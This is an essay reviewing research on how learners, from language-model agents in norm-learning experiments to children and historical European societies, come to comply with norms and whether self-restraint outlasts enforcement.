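In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave language models a sanction that is harder to interpret. A small model has to answer difficult exam questions, and two other models will share their reasoning with it if its messages follow their norm, such as writing more than 400 words or saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the small model breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response."

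Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet. They did much better with a normative module, an extra component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. Wynn and colleagues tried four kinds, none of which worked well for every type of norm. One rewrites the message to resemble the group's, and another puts the norm into words and then applies it. A third tracks what each member of the group seems to expect, and the last compares messages the group accepted with those it refused.

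Wynn and colleagues conclude from this that normative competence requires a "structural prior", a built-in assumption about the form that compliance takes. This has to be true in one sense, because any set of observations fits countless rules. The frown at Ruth's sandwich could have reflected a rule against eating tuna on Tuesdays, or a rule that applies only to people called Ruth. Every learner needs some reason to consider certain rules before others, but that reason need not have anything to do with norms.

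The experiment does not show that a newcomer must be disposed to look for norms before it can learn to comply with them. Each module made the newcomer take account of norms, but it also added a step for rewriting the message and, in some cases, brought in a more capable model. A fairer test would keep the model and the revision step the same, and vary only whether the instructions mention that the group enforces an unstated rule. The first module also counts against the conclusion, because it helped newcomers to comply even though it was not designed to identify a norm and treated the task as copying a style of writing.

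NormGym is further evidence that learners don't need a special component. Its language models had no normative module, only instructions to state what they thought the norm was, and the best of them succeeded more than half the time. A stronger prior can also be a handicap. Ho and colleagues compared two types of dog that interpreted feedback. One considered all 2,592 possible behaviours equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would make sense if each square were good, bad or neutral. People had more success with the first. These results suggest that it helps a learner to know there is a rule to look for, but a sentence of instruction may be enough to provide that knowledge, so the designer may not have to build it in.

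### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Another weakness of the modules was that newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced, which Wynn and colleagues had given to individual members of the group. Newcomers that followed the norm better generally picked up more of these habits. One module wrote down a rule that combined the real norm with three irrelevant habits. The modules designed to pay attention to sanctions copied somewhat less.

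Copying every habit can be sensible when it has no drawback, because one of the habits might turn out to be the norm. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting answers to 200 words and giving group members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers knew about the limit but went on copying, which left them little room for the answer or the norm. With the module model that had previously done best, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, according to earlier research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

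The newcomers could have worked out that a habit was not a rule by comparing members of the group. If one member writes sonnets and another gets full answers without writing any, sonnets cannot be compulsory. Ruth made the same kind of inference from the apples, and the models in NormGym also had trouble with it.

But some models can distinguish a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody punished. The model still succeeded every time with six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than the models Wynn and colleagues used, and a red cross marks a violation much more clearly than a refusal to reply. The chosen norms were also easy for it. Indiscriminate copying therefore seems to depend on the model and on how clear the sanctions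 are.

### Knowing a rule and wanting to keep it

Even a learner that always inferred the right rule would have only normative competence, which a confidence trickster also has. It would still need a motive to comply, and in each of these artificial communities the researchers supplied one. Li and colleagues penalised violations, Wynn and colleagues rewarded compliance with access to better answers, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents an internal penalty for breaking any rule they believed in. Without this internal penalty, the newcomer could still learn the rules by watching the others, but it would break them whenever it wanted an apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do not try to explain where this motive comes from, partly because designers can often make machines want to comply.

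Ruth's two apples don't show why she avoids sardines, either. She may not want more frowns, or she may have come to think it inconsiderate to fill a room with the smell. Her beliefs about the rule could be identical in both cases.

The three-year-olds who corrected Max seem to have had some motive of their own, since they lost nothing if he tilted the board. They had also nearly always copied at least part of the adult's action before they protested. In 20 trials the child had copied none of it, and the child protested in only one of them. But nothing tempted the children to do the action differently, so Schmidt and colleagues could not measure how much they would have given up to keep to the rule.

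## Whether self-restraint outlasts enforcement in human societies

European court records dating back to the thirteenth century show how men behaved under far more temptation than a three-year-old faces in a game, such as when they were armed and a neighbour had just insulted them. If Elias was right that Europeans learned to restrain themselves, killings should have become less common over the centuries. But better policing could also have reduced them. Some modern studies come closer to a removal test because they observe people whom nobody can punish.

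### The decline of homicide in Europe

The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local estimates of homicide rates from before the age of national statistics, and added modern figures for ten countries. On average, 32 in every 100,000 people died by homicide each year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and 41 in the fifteenth. The average then fell to 19 in the sixteenth century, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The decline began in the north-west and reached Italy much later:

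| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 56 |
| 15th century | no data | 45 | 46 | 73 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The early figures are rough, and the first two for Italy are based on fewer than five estimates each. In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides from the previous 25 years. If about 40,000 people lived there, the annual rate was roughly 15 per 100,000. If the population was twice as large, the rate was half that. A twofold error matters little compared with the decline, which Eisner puts at between tenfold and fiftyfold.

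Gaps in the records probably make the decline in homicide look smaller than it was. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a suspect in court, so estimates based on trials miss many early homicides. A change of source can also create a false trend. The apparent sudden drop in German rates around 1400 comes just when historians have to switch from lists of banished suspects to trial records.

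Better medicine can explain little of the fall in English homicide from 23 to 1.6 per 100,000, because the rate had already reached that level by the third quarter of the nineteenth century, before medicine made much difference to the wounded. Modern medicine might account for a halving of the homicide rate. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could probably have saved most of them.

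### Better policing or stronger self-control

Policing does not explain the timing of Europe's decline in homicide well. Eisner notes that medieval and early modern Italian cities had as many as one police officer for every 145 inhabitants and stayed violent. England became peaceful early with a small bureaucracy and weak armed forces, and homicide in the Low Countries fell without a strong central state. In Swedish cities, killings dropped steeply after about 1630 with no matching growth in state intervention.

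Eisner suspects that trust in the state matters more than its power to coerce. He quotes the historian Randolph Roth, who found that the fall in homicide in New England between 1630 and 1800 coincided with growing Protestant and racial solidarity, as the colonists united against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king. The fall did not coincide with stronger courts or better policing. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024) likewise calls successful nation building the key to low homicide rates. According to Rorotoko's *The ultimate causes of various kinds of homicide* (2010), trust in government has coincided with low homicide rates throughout the histories of dozens of nations.

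Self-restraint also weakens when people lose faith in their government. In the United States, according to Rorotoko, killings among unrelated adults peaked during the Revolution, the trade embargo crisis of the early 1800s and the conflict between North and South. These increases were too fast to come from a new generation raised with weaker consciences, so adults who had long since learned the norm against killing must have broken it more often.

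Eisner tested self-control as a cause in *From swords to words* (2015). Since nobody can give medieval people a psychological test, he looked for historical changes that might have trained self-control or accompanied its spread. His lecture slides, *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, set out the hypotheses and the data:

| Hypothesis | Data |
|---|---|
| Elites became peaceful before everyone else | Violent deaths among 1,513 European rulers and among men in a dictionary of British biography |
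| Authorities replaced spectacular punishment with discipline and prison | Executions in 17 series, mostly from cities, 1200–1800 |
| Reading trained people in self-control | Printed books per 1,000 people in 13 regions, 1450–1800 |
| Victorian temperance and home life trained them further | Alcohol consumption in England, Norway, Sweden and Denmark |
| Western culture turned away from self-control in the 1960s and back to it in the 1990s | How often English books mentioned subjects such as drugs, shame and honesty, 1950–2008 |

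Executions and homicides declined together, so more frequent executions cannot explain why people killed less. Courts may still have caught killers more reliably. Book production accounts for 54% of the variation in homicide rates when both are on logarithmic scales. But book production rose over the same centuries in which homicide fell, and anything else that grew steadily, such as trade, would also correlate strongly with homicide.

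Medieval Oxford fits poorly with the idea that reading makes people peaceful. Eisner, Brown and colleagues, in *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities*, mapped 355 killings in fourteenth-century London, York and Oxford. The University of Cambridge reports that Oxford's homicide rate was four to five times that of the other two cities. When coroners knew an Oxford killer's background, they recorded it as *clericus* in 75% of cases. The term probably meant a student or another member of the university, a group that was among the most literate in England.

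Evidence from recent decades does not separate the effects of self-restraint from those of external control. Homicide roughly doubled in northern Europe after the 1960s and has since fallen. Eisner hypothesizes that the decline reflects a return to self-control, but security cameras and stricter policing spread in the same period. Teenagers may also have had fewer temptations, which could reduce crime without any increase in self-restraint. Oberwittler and Svensson (2025) review studies of the fall in youth crime in the United States and Scandinavia, in which the strongest predictors were less unsupervised time with friends and less drinking.

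Medieval killers did not always lack self-restraint. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living respectably. A man in his position was following a norm of answering insults with force. As people came to care less about honour, men had less reason to fight, so the homicide rate could have fallen without any increase in self-control.

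Most of the fall in killings came from fewer fights between men in public, and by the end of the nineteenth century more than half of all killings in countries such as England and Sweden took place within families. Suppose family members committed 5% of killings when the rate was 20 per 100,000, and half of them when it was 1.6. Killings within families would then have fallen only from 1 to 0.8 per 100,000, while all others fell from 19 to 0.8. If people had become more self-controlled in general, killings should have fallen sharply at home too, where tempers run high and no outsider is watching.

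### Duerr's objection and Elias's reply

Hans Peter Duerr argued against Elias in *The Myth of the Civilising Process* (five volumes, 1988–2002) that people everywhere, including medieval Europeans, feel shame about their bodies. Elias had treated pictures of naked men and women in bathhouses as signs of a relaxed attitude to nudity. Duerr replied that many of these pictures showed brothels. He also collected reports of peoples who wear very little but have strict rules about where one may look.

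Duerr added that villagers who had known each other all their lives watched one another more closely than strangers in a modern city do. If so, medieval people may have behaved well largely because their neighbours were watching rather than out of conscience. This partly supports Elias, because people who behave well among strangers must be relying on something other than their neighbours.

Elias replied in the newspaper *Die Zeit* in 1988 that he had never claimed any people lived without shame or self-restraint. His theory, he wrote, was about changes in the degree and pattern of both. This fairly answers the charge that he thought medieval people were shameless. But it also means that no single example of medieval modesty can refute him, and neither he nor his critic could measure how much shame people felt.

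Other historians have questioned Elias's picture of hot-tempered medieval warriors. According to Linklater and Mennell, these historians argue that lords displayed anger deliberately, to warn an opponent that a feud would follow unless he settled. Choosing when to show anger takes considerable self-control. Linklater and Mennell respond by citing research showing that medieval negotiations often broke down and ended in deaths. This does not settle the dispute, because a calculated threat works only if people sometimes carry it out.

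### Organised killing under Nazism

According to Linklater and Mennell, the anthropologist Edmund Leach remarked that while Elias was formulating his theory, "Hitler was refuting the argument on the grandest scale." Homicide statistics do not reflect this violence because they leave out killing by states. Eisner's average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland between 1925 and 1949, for example, is 1.4 per 100,000.

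Elias regarded Nazism as a regression into barbarism and looked for its causes in German history. He argued that the German middle classes had given up the humanist values they held in the eighteenth century and adopted the aristocracy's military code. He had already warned in *The Civilizing Process* that civilised restraint would crumble very quickly if people became as insecure as they had once been. He also cited the revulsion that followed the discovery of the Nazis' crimes as a sign that civilised attitudes had survived. But people sacrifice very little by condemning a defeated regime, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

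The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman thought that modern organisation had itself made the Holocaust possible. Johan Goudsblom's "paradox of pacification" helps explain how. People who use violence together must not fight each other, so an effective army or police force depends on internal peace and discipline. The self-control that keeps officials from attacking their colleagues can therefore also help a state commit murder.

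Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. In July 1942 the battalion received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and others dropped out once the shooting had begun. The battalion shot about 1,500 people, and Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men in the firing squads avoided killing.

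Those who refused faced no serious punishment, so fear of it does not explain why most men took part. Browning emphasises pressure from comrades, since anyone who refused left the others to do the killing. Many of the men were shaken afterwards and drank heavily, which suggests that they still felt the norm against killing to some degree, but that the wish to stand by their comrades outweighed it.

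Later massacres troubled them less, so it seems more likely that their unease was learned and wore off than that it was a fixed inner penalty. They may also have come to believe Nazi propaganda that the norm against killing did not protect Jews. Most people have always made an exception to that norm for enemies in war, and a government that can widen the exception does not need to weaken anyone's self-control.

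These men's restraint depended heavily on circumstances, including who gave the orders, what their comrades did and whom they regarded as fully human. Many of them had probably never hurt anyone in civilian life, but that did not predict how they would behave when an authority approved of killing and their comrades expected it.

### Diplomats who ignored parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted the unpaid tickets of diplomats from nearly 150 countries over the five years before that date. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 each per year and Egypt's about 140, while those from Norway, Sweden and Japan had none. Diplomats from countries with more corruption generally left more tickets unpaid.

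The city then gained the power to confiscate the diplomatic number plates of repeat offenders, and unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%. Some diplomats may have started paying their fines instead of parking legally, but a drop this large shows that most offenders had been responding to the lack of a penalty.

The diplomats with no tickets are harder to explain. They knew they were immune, so a pure sanction tracker among them would have parked wherever it was convenient. They may have internalised a norm of obeying traffic rules, or they may have kept up a habit from home. A habit can last five years or much longer if nothing disrupts it. Their own foreign ministries could also have disciplined them for embarrassing their country. The study separates sanction trackers from everyone else but does not distinguish internalisation from habit.

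### Rule-following after the Kuba Kingdom

If strong states teach people to restrain themselves, as Elias thought, people whose ancestors lived under one might still follow rules better. Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel tested this in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017). The Kuba Kingdom, which King Shyaam founded in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century, had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution. Its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chieftaincies. The researchers compared people in today's Democratic Republic of the Congo whose ancestors came from inside the kingdom with others whose ancestors came from just outside it.

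Participants privately rolled a die to decide whether each banknote in a series went to them or to someone else. Nobody could check an individual roll, but chance would give each side about half the money, so the researchers could detect cheating from the averages. People of Kuba descent kept more than people from outside the kingdom. They also stole more in a second task.

The researchers suggest that parents put less effort into teaching their children to follow rules when courts and police will enforce those rules anyway. Enforcement would then replace self-restraint rather than instill it. But the descendants of the kingdom's subjects may also have learned to distrust authority, if officials treated their ancestors unfairly. This would fit Eisner's view that a state's legitimacy matters more than its strength. Cheating an experimenter also differs from attacking a neighbour, so the kingdom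 could have reduced violence while weakening honesty.

The kingdom lost its independence around 1900, so none of the participants had lived under its enforcement at its strongest. The study therefore concerns what families pass on, and it offers little evidence about why any one person was honest. Someone from outside the kingdom who reported the rolls truthfully might have valued honesty for its own sake or told the truth out of habit.

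### A fine that made parents later

Enforcement may weaken a norm within weeks. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at its new level. The four centres that never had a fine saw no similar rise.

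The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Suppose being late is worth 12 shekels to a parent and the guilt is as bad as losing 15. The parent comes on time, because being late is worth 12 − 15 = −3. If the 10-shekel fine replaces the guilt, being late is worth 12 − 10 = 2, and the parent comes late. Abolishing the fine would restore punctuality if the guilt came back, but it seems not to have, at least within four weeks.

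On this account, however, lateness should have increased again when the centres dropped the fine, and it did not. Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. At first, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. From the fine, they learned that the worst consequence was a small payment. If so, they had been sanction trackers all along and had overestimated the sanction. Both explanations fit the results, so the experiment shows that a sanction can undermine compliance, but not why the parents had complied before.

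### Habits that carry over to strangers

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tried to create such compliance from scratch in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Their participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each can do better by refusing to cooperate. For some participants, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating could benefit these players, because a partner who felt cheated had time to retaliate. For the others, the chance was only 1 in 8, so most games ended after one round. Cooperation became common in the long games and rare in the short ones.

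Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, in which nobody could retaliate later. Participants from the long games gave away more money, trusted others more and were more willing to punish selfishness. The difference appeared mainly among people who tended to give the first answer that came to mind in a short reasoning test, as expected if habit was responsible. More reflective people seem to have noticed that the situation had changed.

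Less than an hour of play is unlikely to have given participants a new life goal. Generosity in anonymous one-off games, which Andrighetto and colleagues cite as a sign of internalised norms, can therefore come from habit. Participants may also have been generous because they expected the next partner to cooperate, having just met many who did. They played too few one-off games to discover that selfishness now earned more, so the experiment does not show how long the effect would last.

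The rule in the traffic-light experiments by Gächter and colleagues was too new for anyone to have a specific habit of obeying it, but much of the compliance depended on what people expected others to think and do. In *Norm Dynamics*, Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023) describe how such expectations can keep a norm going after people have stopped believing in it. Everyone might privately consider a rule pointless and still obey it because they assume everyone else takes it seriously, a misjudgment of others' views that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

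Researchers could separate habit from internalisation by combining the two designs. They might pay people to cross on red several dozen times, while making clear that the rule still stood and that others still approved of it, and then stop the payments. People who had waited out of habit would have learned that crossing on red is quick and harmless, and should keep doing it. Those who had internalised the rule should go back to waiting for green.

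## Why the same discipline affects children differently

Similar discipline can affect children differently. One child may burst into tears when scolded for touching a vase and never touch it again, while her brother touches it again within minutes. If feedback alone created consciences, children who received similar discipline should grow up similarly restrained. Psychologists have compared children's responses to similar discipline, and have also varied the discipline given to children who are alike.

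### Willing and reluctant obedience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, distinguishes two ways young children obey. In committed compliance, a child eagerly takes up a parent's demand as if it were the child's own idea. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only while the parent keeps up the pressure.

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, observed 108 children, most of them at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Mothers asked their children to tidy up many toys and, in another room, forbade them to touch attractive toys on a shelf. Observers rated the child's behaviour in 30-second segments. They counted compliance as committed if, for example, the child went from one pile of toys to the next without a reminder, or looked at the shelf and said "no touch". Compliance was situational if the child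 tidied only when her mother stepped in, or drew back from the shelf but soon hovered near it again.

Children accepted the ban much more readily than the chore. Between 14 and 45 months, committed compliance with the ban rose from 40% to 85% of segments, while committed compliance with tidying rose only from 14% to 29%. Fearful children complied more willingly with the ban, since fear can keep a child away from a shelf, but they were no more willing to put toys in a basket.

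The mother then repeated the ban and left the child with the forbidden toys for eight minutes. An unfamiliar woman came in for one of those minutes and played with some of the toys. Children who had complied willingly with the ban kept to it better without their mothers, even after Kochanska and her co-authors controlled for how forcefully the mothers used their power. Those who had complied reluctantly kept to it less well. The correlations were modest, rarely above 0.4. Eight minutes is a short time to test whether obedience lasts without the mother, and a child whose mother is behind the door may expect her to find out. The results show that willing obedience lasts longer than reluctant obedience, but a willing child may still have acquired only a habit.

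### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska also asked whether children with different temperaments need different parenting. *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) studied 103 children aged two to three, then assessed the consciences of 99 of them at age four and 90 at age five. *Conscience grows on temperamental ground* (Bower, 1997) describes one of the tests. Children had three minutes alone to guess which animals were under some pieces of cloth, and were told to touch with only one finger and not to peek. They also answered questions about moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a bully's victim.

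Gentle discipline, which relies more on guidance and explanation than on threats or force, predicted a stronger conscience at age four among children who had been fearful as toddlers. It made little difference among fearless children, for whom a secure attachment to a responsive mother predicted conscience at both four and five. The overall pattern was weaker at age five.

Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, attribute the difference to how much anxiety discipline causes in a child. A quiet reprimand makes a fearful child uneasy enough to change her behaviour without overwhelming her. A fearless child barely notices it, and punishing him harder until he does is likely to make him angry and resentful. He needs another reason to cooperate. If he has a warm relationship with his parent, he enjoys being with her and is willing to go along with what she wants.

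In *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children*, Fowles and Kochanska (2000) replaced the earlier measure of fearfulness with changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, and found the same two patterns. This supports the role of arousal but is not an independent replication, because this follow-up used the same children.

Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, studied two new groups, of 106 and 102 families. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted better outcomes for fearless children. The second group also included fathers. A good relationship with the father had no such special effect, but fearful children did worse when their fathers disciplined them forcefully. These patterns appeared only when the researchers used measurements from the child's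 second year.

Kochanska's group later followed 200 families with babies born in 2017 or 2018 and observed the children at age four and a half with no adult in the room. Fearless children again broke fewer rules if they had a warm relationship with their mothers. More forceful discipline by mothers was associated with more rule-breaking among fearful children but not among fearless ones. Neither pattern appeared with fathers.

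The same study also found that similar discipline was associated with opposite results in different children. When the children were 16 months old, the researchers buckled them tightly into a car seat for a minute to see how angry they became. Among the angriest children, those whose mothers used more forceful discipline when they were three tended to break more rules later. Among the calmest, more forceful discipline was associated with less rule-breaking, though this association was only about half as strong.

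Cornell and Frick (2007) found a different pattern in *The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles*, a study of 87 preschool children whom teachers had identified as especially bold or inhibited. The inhibited children showed more guilt and empathy regardless of how their parents treated them. Bold children showed less guilt if their mothers disciplined them inconsistently, and more if their mothers had authoritarian attitudes. Strictness may therefore help some bold children. But mothers reported both their own parenting and their children's guilt, and strict mothers may be quicker to see guilt in their children.

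The link between a warm mother and conscience in fearless children has held up best. The evidence comes almost entirely from one research group and from mostly white families in the American Midwest, so the link needs testing elsewhere.

### Psychopathy and learning from punishment

People with psychopathy show little remorse or empathy and often exploit others. Children with callous-unemotional traits show a similar lack of guilt and concern. If these people have received ordinary discipline, their lack of conscience could reveal the dispositions that other learners already have when they are disciplined.

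In *A Study of Anxiety in the Sociopathic Personality* (1957), David Lykken tested how offenders learn from punishment. Participants had to learn a sequence of 20 choices, each with four levers. One lever was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic offenders learned the correct sequence about as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Lykken concluded that they felt too little fear in advance for punishment to guide them.

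This might be a general deficit in learning from punishment, in which case no sanction would teach such people much. Or they may learn normally from penalties they mind, but not mind some that restrain other people. Frank Schmauk's 1970 experiment supports the second explanation. Schmauk used a similar task with three punishments: a shock, the experimenter's disapproval and the loss of money. Psychopathic offenders were poor at avoiding shocks and disapproval, but learned to avoid losing money as well as the other participants did.

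Joseph Newman and David Kosson found another exception in 1986. Psychopathic offenders learned normally when they only had to avoid punishments, but did badly when they could also win rewards. They may fail to notice warnings while pursuing something they want. Neither result fits a general inability to learn from punishment.

The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that the missing disposition is an aversion to other people's distress. Many animals break off an attack when their opponent signals submission, and Blair thought that human distress has a similar effect. A toddler who hits another child and sees him cry finds this unpleasant, and gradually the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. The feedback comes from the victim, so nobody has to punish the toddler. A child who is indifferent to crying would not learn this way, however often he saw other children cry.

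Cornell and Frick cite evidence that callous-unemotional children react less to distressing scenes and have difficulty recognising fear and sadness. But in a 2006 study, Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with these traits recognised fearful faces much better when they were told to look at the eyes. Some of these children may be able to respond to distress but fail to look for it.

Blair also thought that people with psychopathy would confuse moral rules, such as those against hitting, with conventions, such as those about dress, and his own small study supported this. In 2012, however, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a test that made it harder to score well by calling everything wrong, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict the results. Many of these prisoners seem to know what others consider wrong without being much moved by it, like the confidence trickster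 who has normative competence but no wish to comply.

Recent reviews have weakened the simplest versions of Lykken's and Blair's theories. Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues (2016) concluded that people with psychopathy are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but found little evidence that they cannot feel fear. Philip Deming and colleagues (2022) reviewed brain scans of the amygdala, which is central to Blair's later work, and most analyses showed no difference linked to psychopathy. Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner (2019) proposed that callous-unemotional traits develop when a child is insensitive to threat and also gets little pleasure from being close to others.

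This last proposal fits Kochanska's findings well, since a child with both characteristics would have neither the unease that makes gentle discipline work nor the affection that can replace it. Fowles and Kochanska likewise interpret the lovelessness of people with psychopathy as a sign that socialization through attachment has failed.

In a 2005 study, David Hawes and Mark Dadds taught the same parenting methods to the families of 56 boys aged four to eight with conduct problems. Rewarding good behaviour helped boys with and without callous-unemotional traits. Time-out, in which a child sits alone for a few minutes, worked less well for the boys with these traits and upset them less, perhaps because they hardly felt it as a punishment.

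The evidence favours missing dispositions over a general failure to learn. But indifference to other people can't be the whole explanation, because Lykken's shocks hurt only the participants.

### Mild and severe threats

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested the same 22 children, aged about four, under a mild threat and a severe one, about 45 days apart. Each child ranked five toys. An experimenter then forbade the child to play with the second favourite and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back.

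No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so the experiment measured changes in how much the children liked the toy, not in their restraint. Some weeks later, half the children took part in a comparison in which the experimenter took the toy away with him and made no threat.

| | Liked the toy more afterwards | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
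| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy removed, no threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Children tended to want the toy more after going without it, unless they had resisted it under a mild threat. Aronson and Carlsmith attributed this exception to insufficient justification. A child who obeys a mild threat has a harder time explaining why she left the toy alone than one who obeys a severe threat, so she feels an uncomfortable conflict, called cognitive dissonance, between wanting the toy and not playing with it. She can reduce the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't much fun.

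Festinger and Carlsmith, in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), had already suggested a formula for this discomfort:

dissonance = D ÷ (D + C)

Dissonance equals D/(D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did and C is the total weight of those that support it. Suppose a child obeys a threat not to play with a toy whose appeal has a weight of 6. A severe threat with a weight of 18 leaves a dissonance of 6/24, or 0.25, while a mild threat with a weight of 6 leaves 6/12, or 0.5. If the child in the mild condition lowers the toy's appeal to 2, her dissonance falls to 2/8, or 0.25. The formula also implies that the best threat is only just strong enough to make the child obey, because a child who disobeys has nothing to justify.

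The change in liking did not clearly last. Eleven children had started with each condition. Among them, five in the mild group liked the toy less after 45 days, compared with two in the severe group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Jonathan Freedman tested whether restraint lasts in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He forbade boys to play with an attractive robot, using either a mild or a severe threat, and nearly all obeyed. Several weeks later, a different adult left the boys with the same toys, none of them now forbidden. About two-thirds of the boys who had been severely threatened played with the robot, compared with about three in ten of those who had been mildly threatened. With other boys, Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, so they had less need to restrain themselves. Among these boys, the severity of the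 threat made no such difference.

A simple account of learned fear predicts the opposite: boys given the severe threat should avoid the robot more, because they expect worse consequences from touching it and never touch it to find out otherwise. Boys who were only tracking sanctions should have played with the robot equally often in both groups, because neither threat still applied. The results suggest that the boys' own explanation of why they had obeyed affected what they did later.

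Self-perception, as well as dissonance, could explain the toy experiments. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* presents them as cases of self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from what they do. A child who leaves a toy alone may conclude, without any discomfort, that she can't have wanted it very much. Under either explanation, she has not necessarily internalised the norm, because someone who no longer wants a toy doesn't need a conscience to leave it alone, just as people who have lost the urge to spit don't need self-restraint.

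A 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper gives better evidence of a change that extends beyond children's attitude to a toy. Children who had resisted playing with a toy under a mild threat were later less likely to cheat in an unrelated game than those who had resisted under a severe one. They may have come to think of themselves as well behaved, since disliking the toy would not have made them more honest.

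Neither of the original toy experiments seems to have had a large modern replication, and a related finding failed to replicate in one. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, early researchers came to regard free choice as necessary for dissonance to change attitudes. For example, Linder, Cooper and Jones found in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967) that small payments changed attitudes more than large ones only when people felt free to refuse. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a study in which 39 laboratories asked nearly 4,900 students to write essays. Students who argued against their own views changed their attitudes, but they changed no more when the researchers emphasised that they were free to refuse.

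That experiment weakens the theory that made Freedman's result seem predictable. It does not refute the result itself, because it involved adults and essays, but the result now rests mainly on small studies from the 1960s and 1970s.

### Whether the child accepts the message

In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argue, without appealing to dissonance, that discipline leads to internalisation only if the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it. Children are more likely to accept a message if they think the parent's response is fair, if they want to please the parent, and if the value seems like their own idea.

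Each of these conditions can fail separately. A terrified child may remember the shouting but not the reason for it. A fearless child may understand the reason but not care, unless he is attached to the person speaking. A child who obeys a severe threat may accept the rule for now but see it as the adult's rule. On this view, a severe punishment can be less effective than a mild one because it changes what the child thinks the episode was about. This view also fits the evidence that people use sanctions to communicate.

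The meaning of a punishment also depends on what children are used to. *Children's Perceptions of Maternal Hostility as a Mediator* reports that, among 349 young people aged 9 to 16 in St Kitts, physical punishment harmed psychological adjustment partly by making them feel rejected by their parents. In 2005, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues compared families in six countries and found that physical discipline was associated with more aggression and anxiety in children, but less strongly where it was common. These studies measured adjustment, not conscience, but they show that a record of what the parent did doesn't fully describe a sanction.

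Grusec and Goodnow's account is flexible enough to explain almost any result once the result is known. To test it, researchers would have to ask children what they thought a parent meant and whether they agreed with it, then check whether the answers predicted restraint better than the discipline did.

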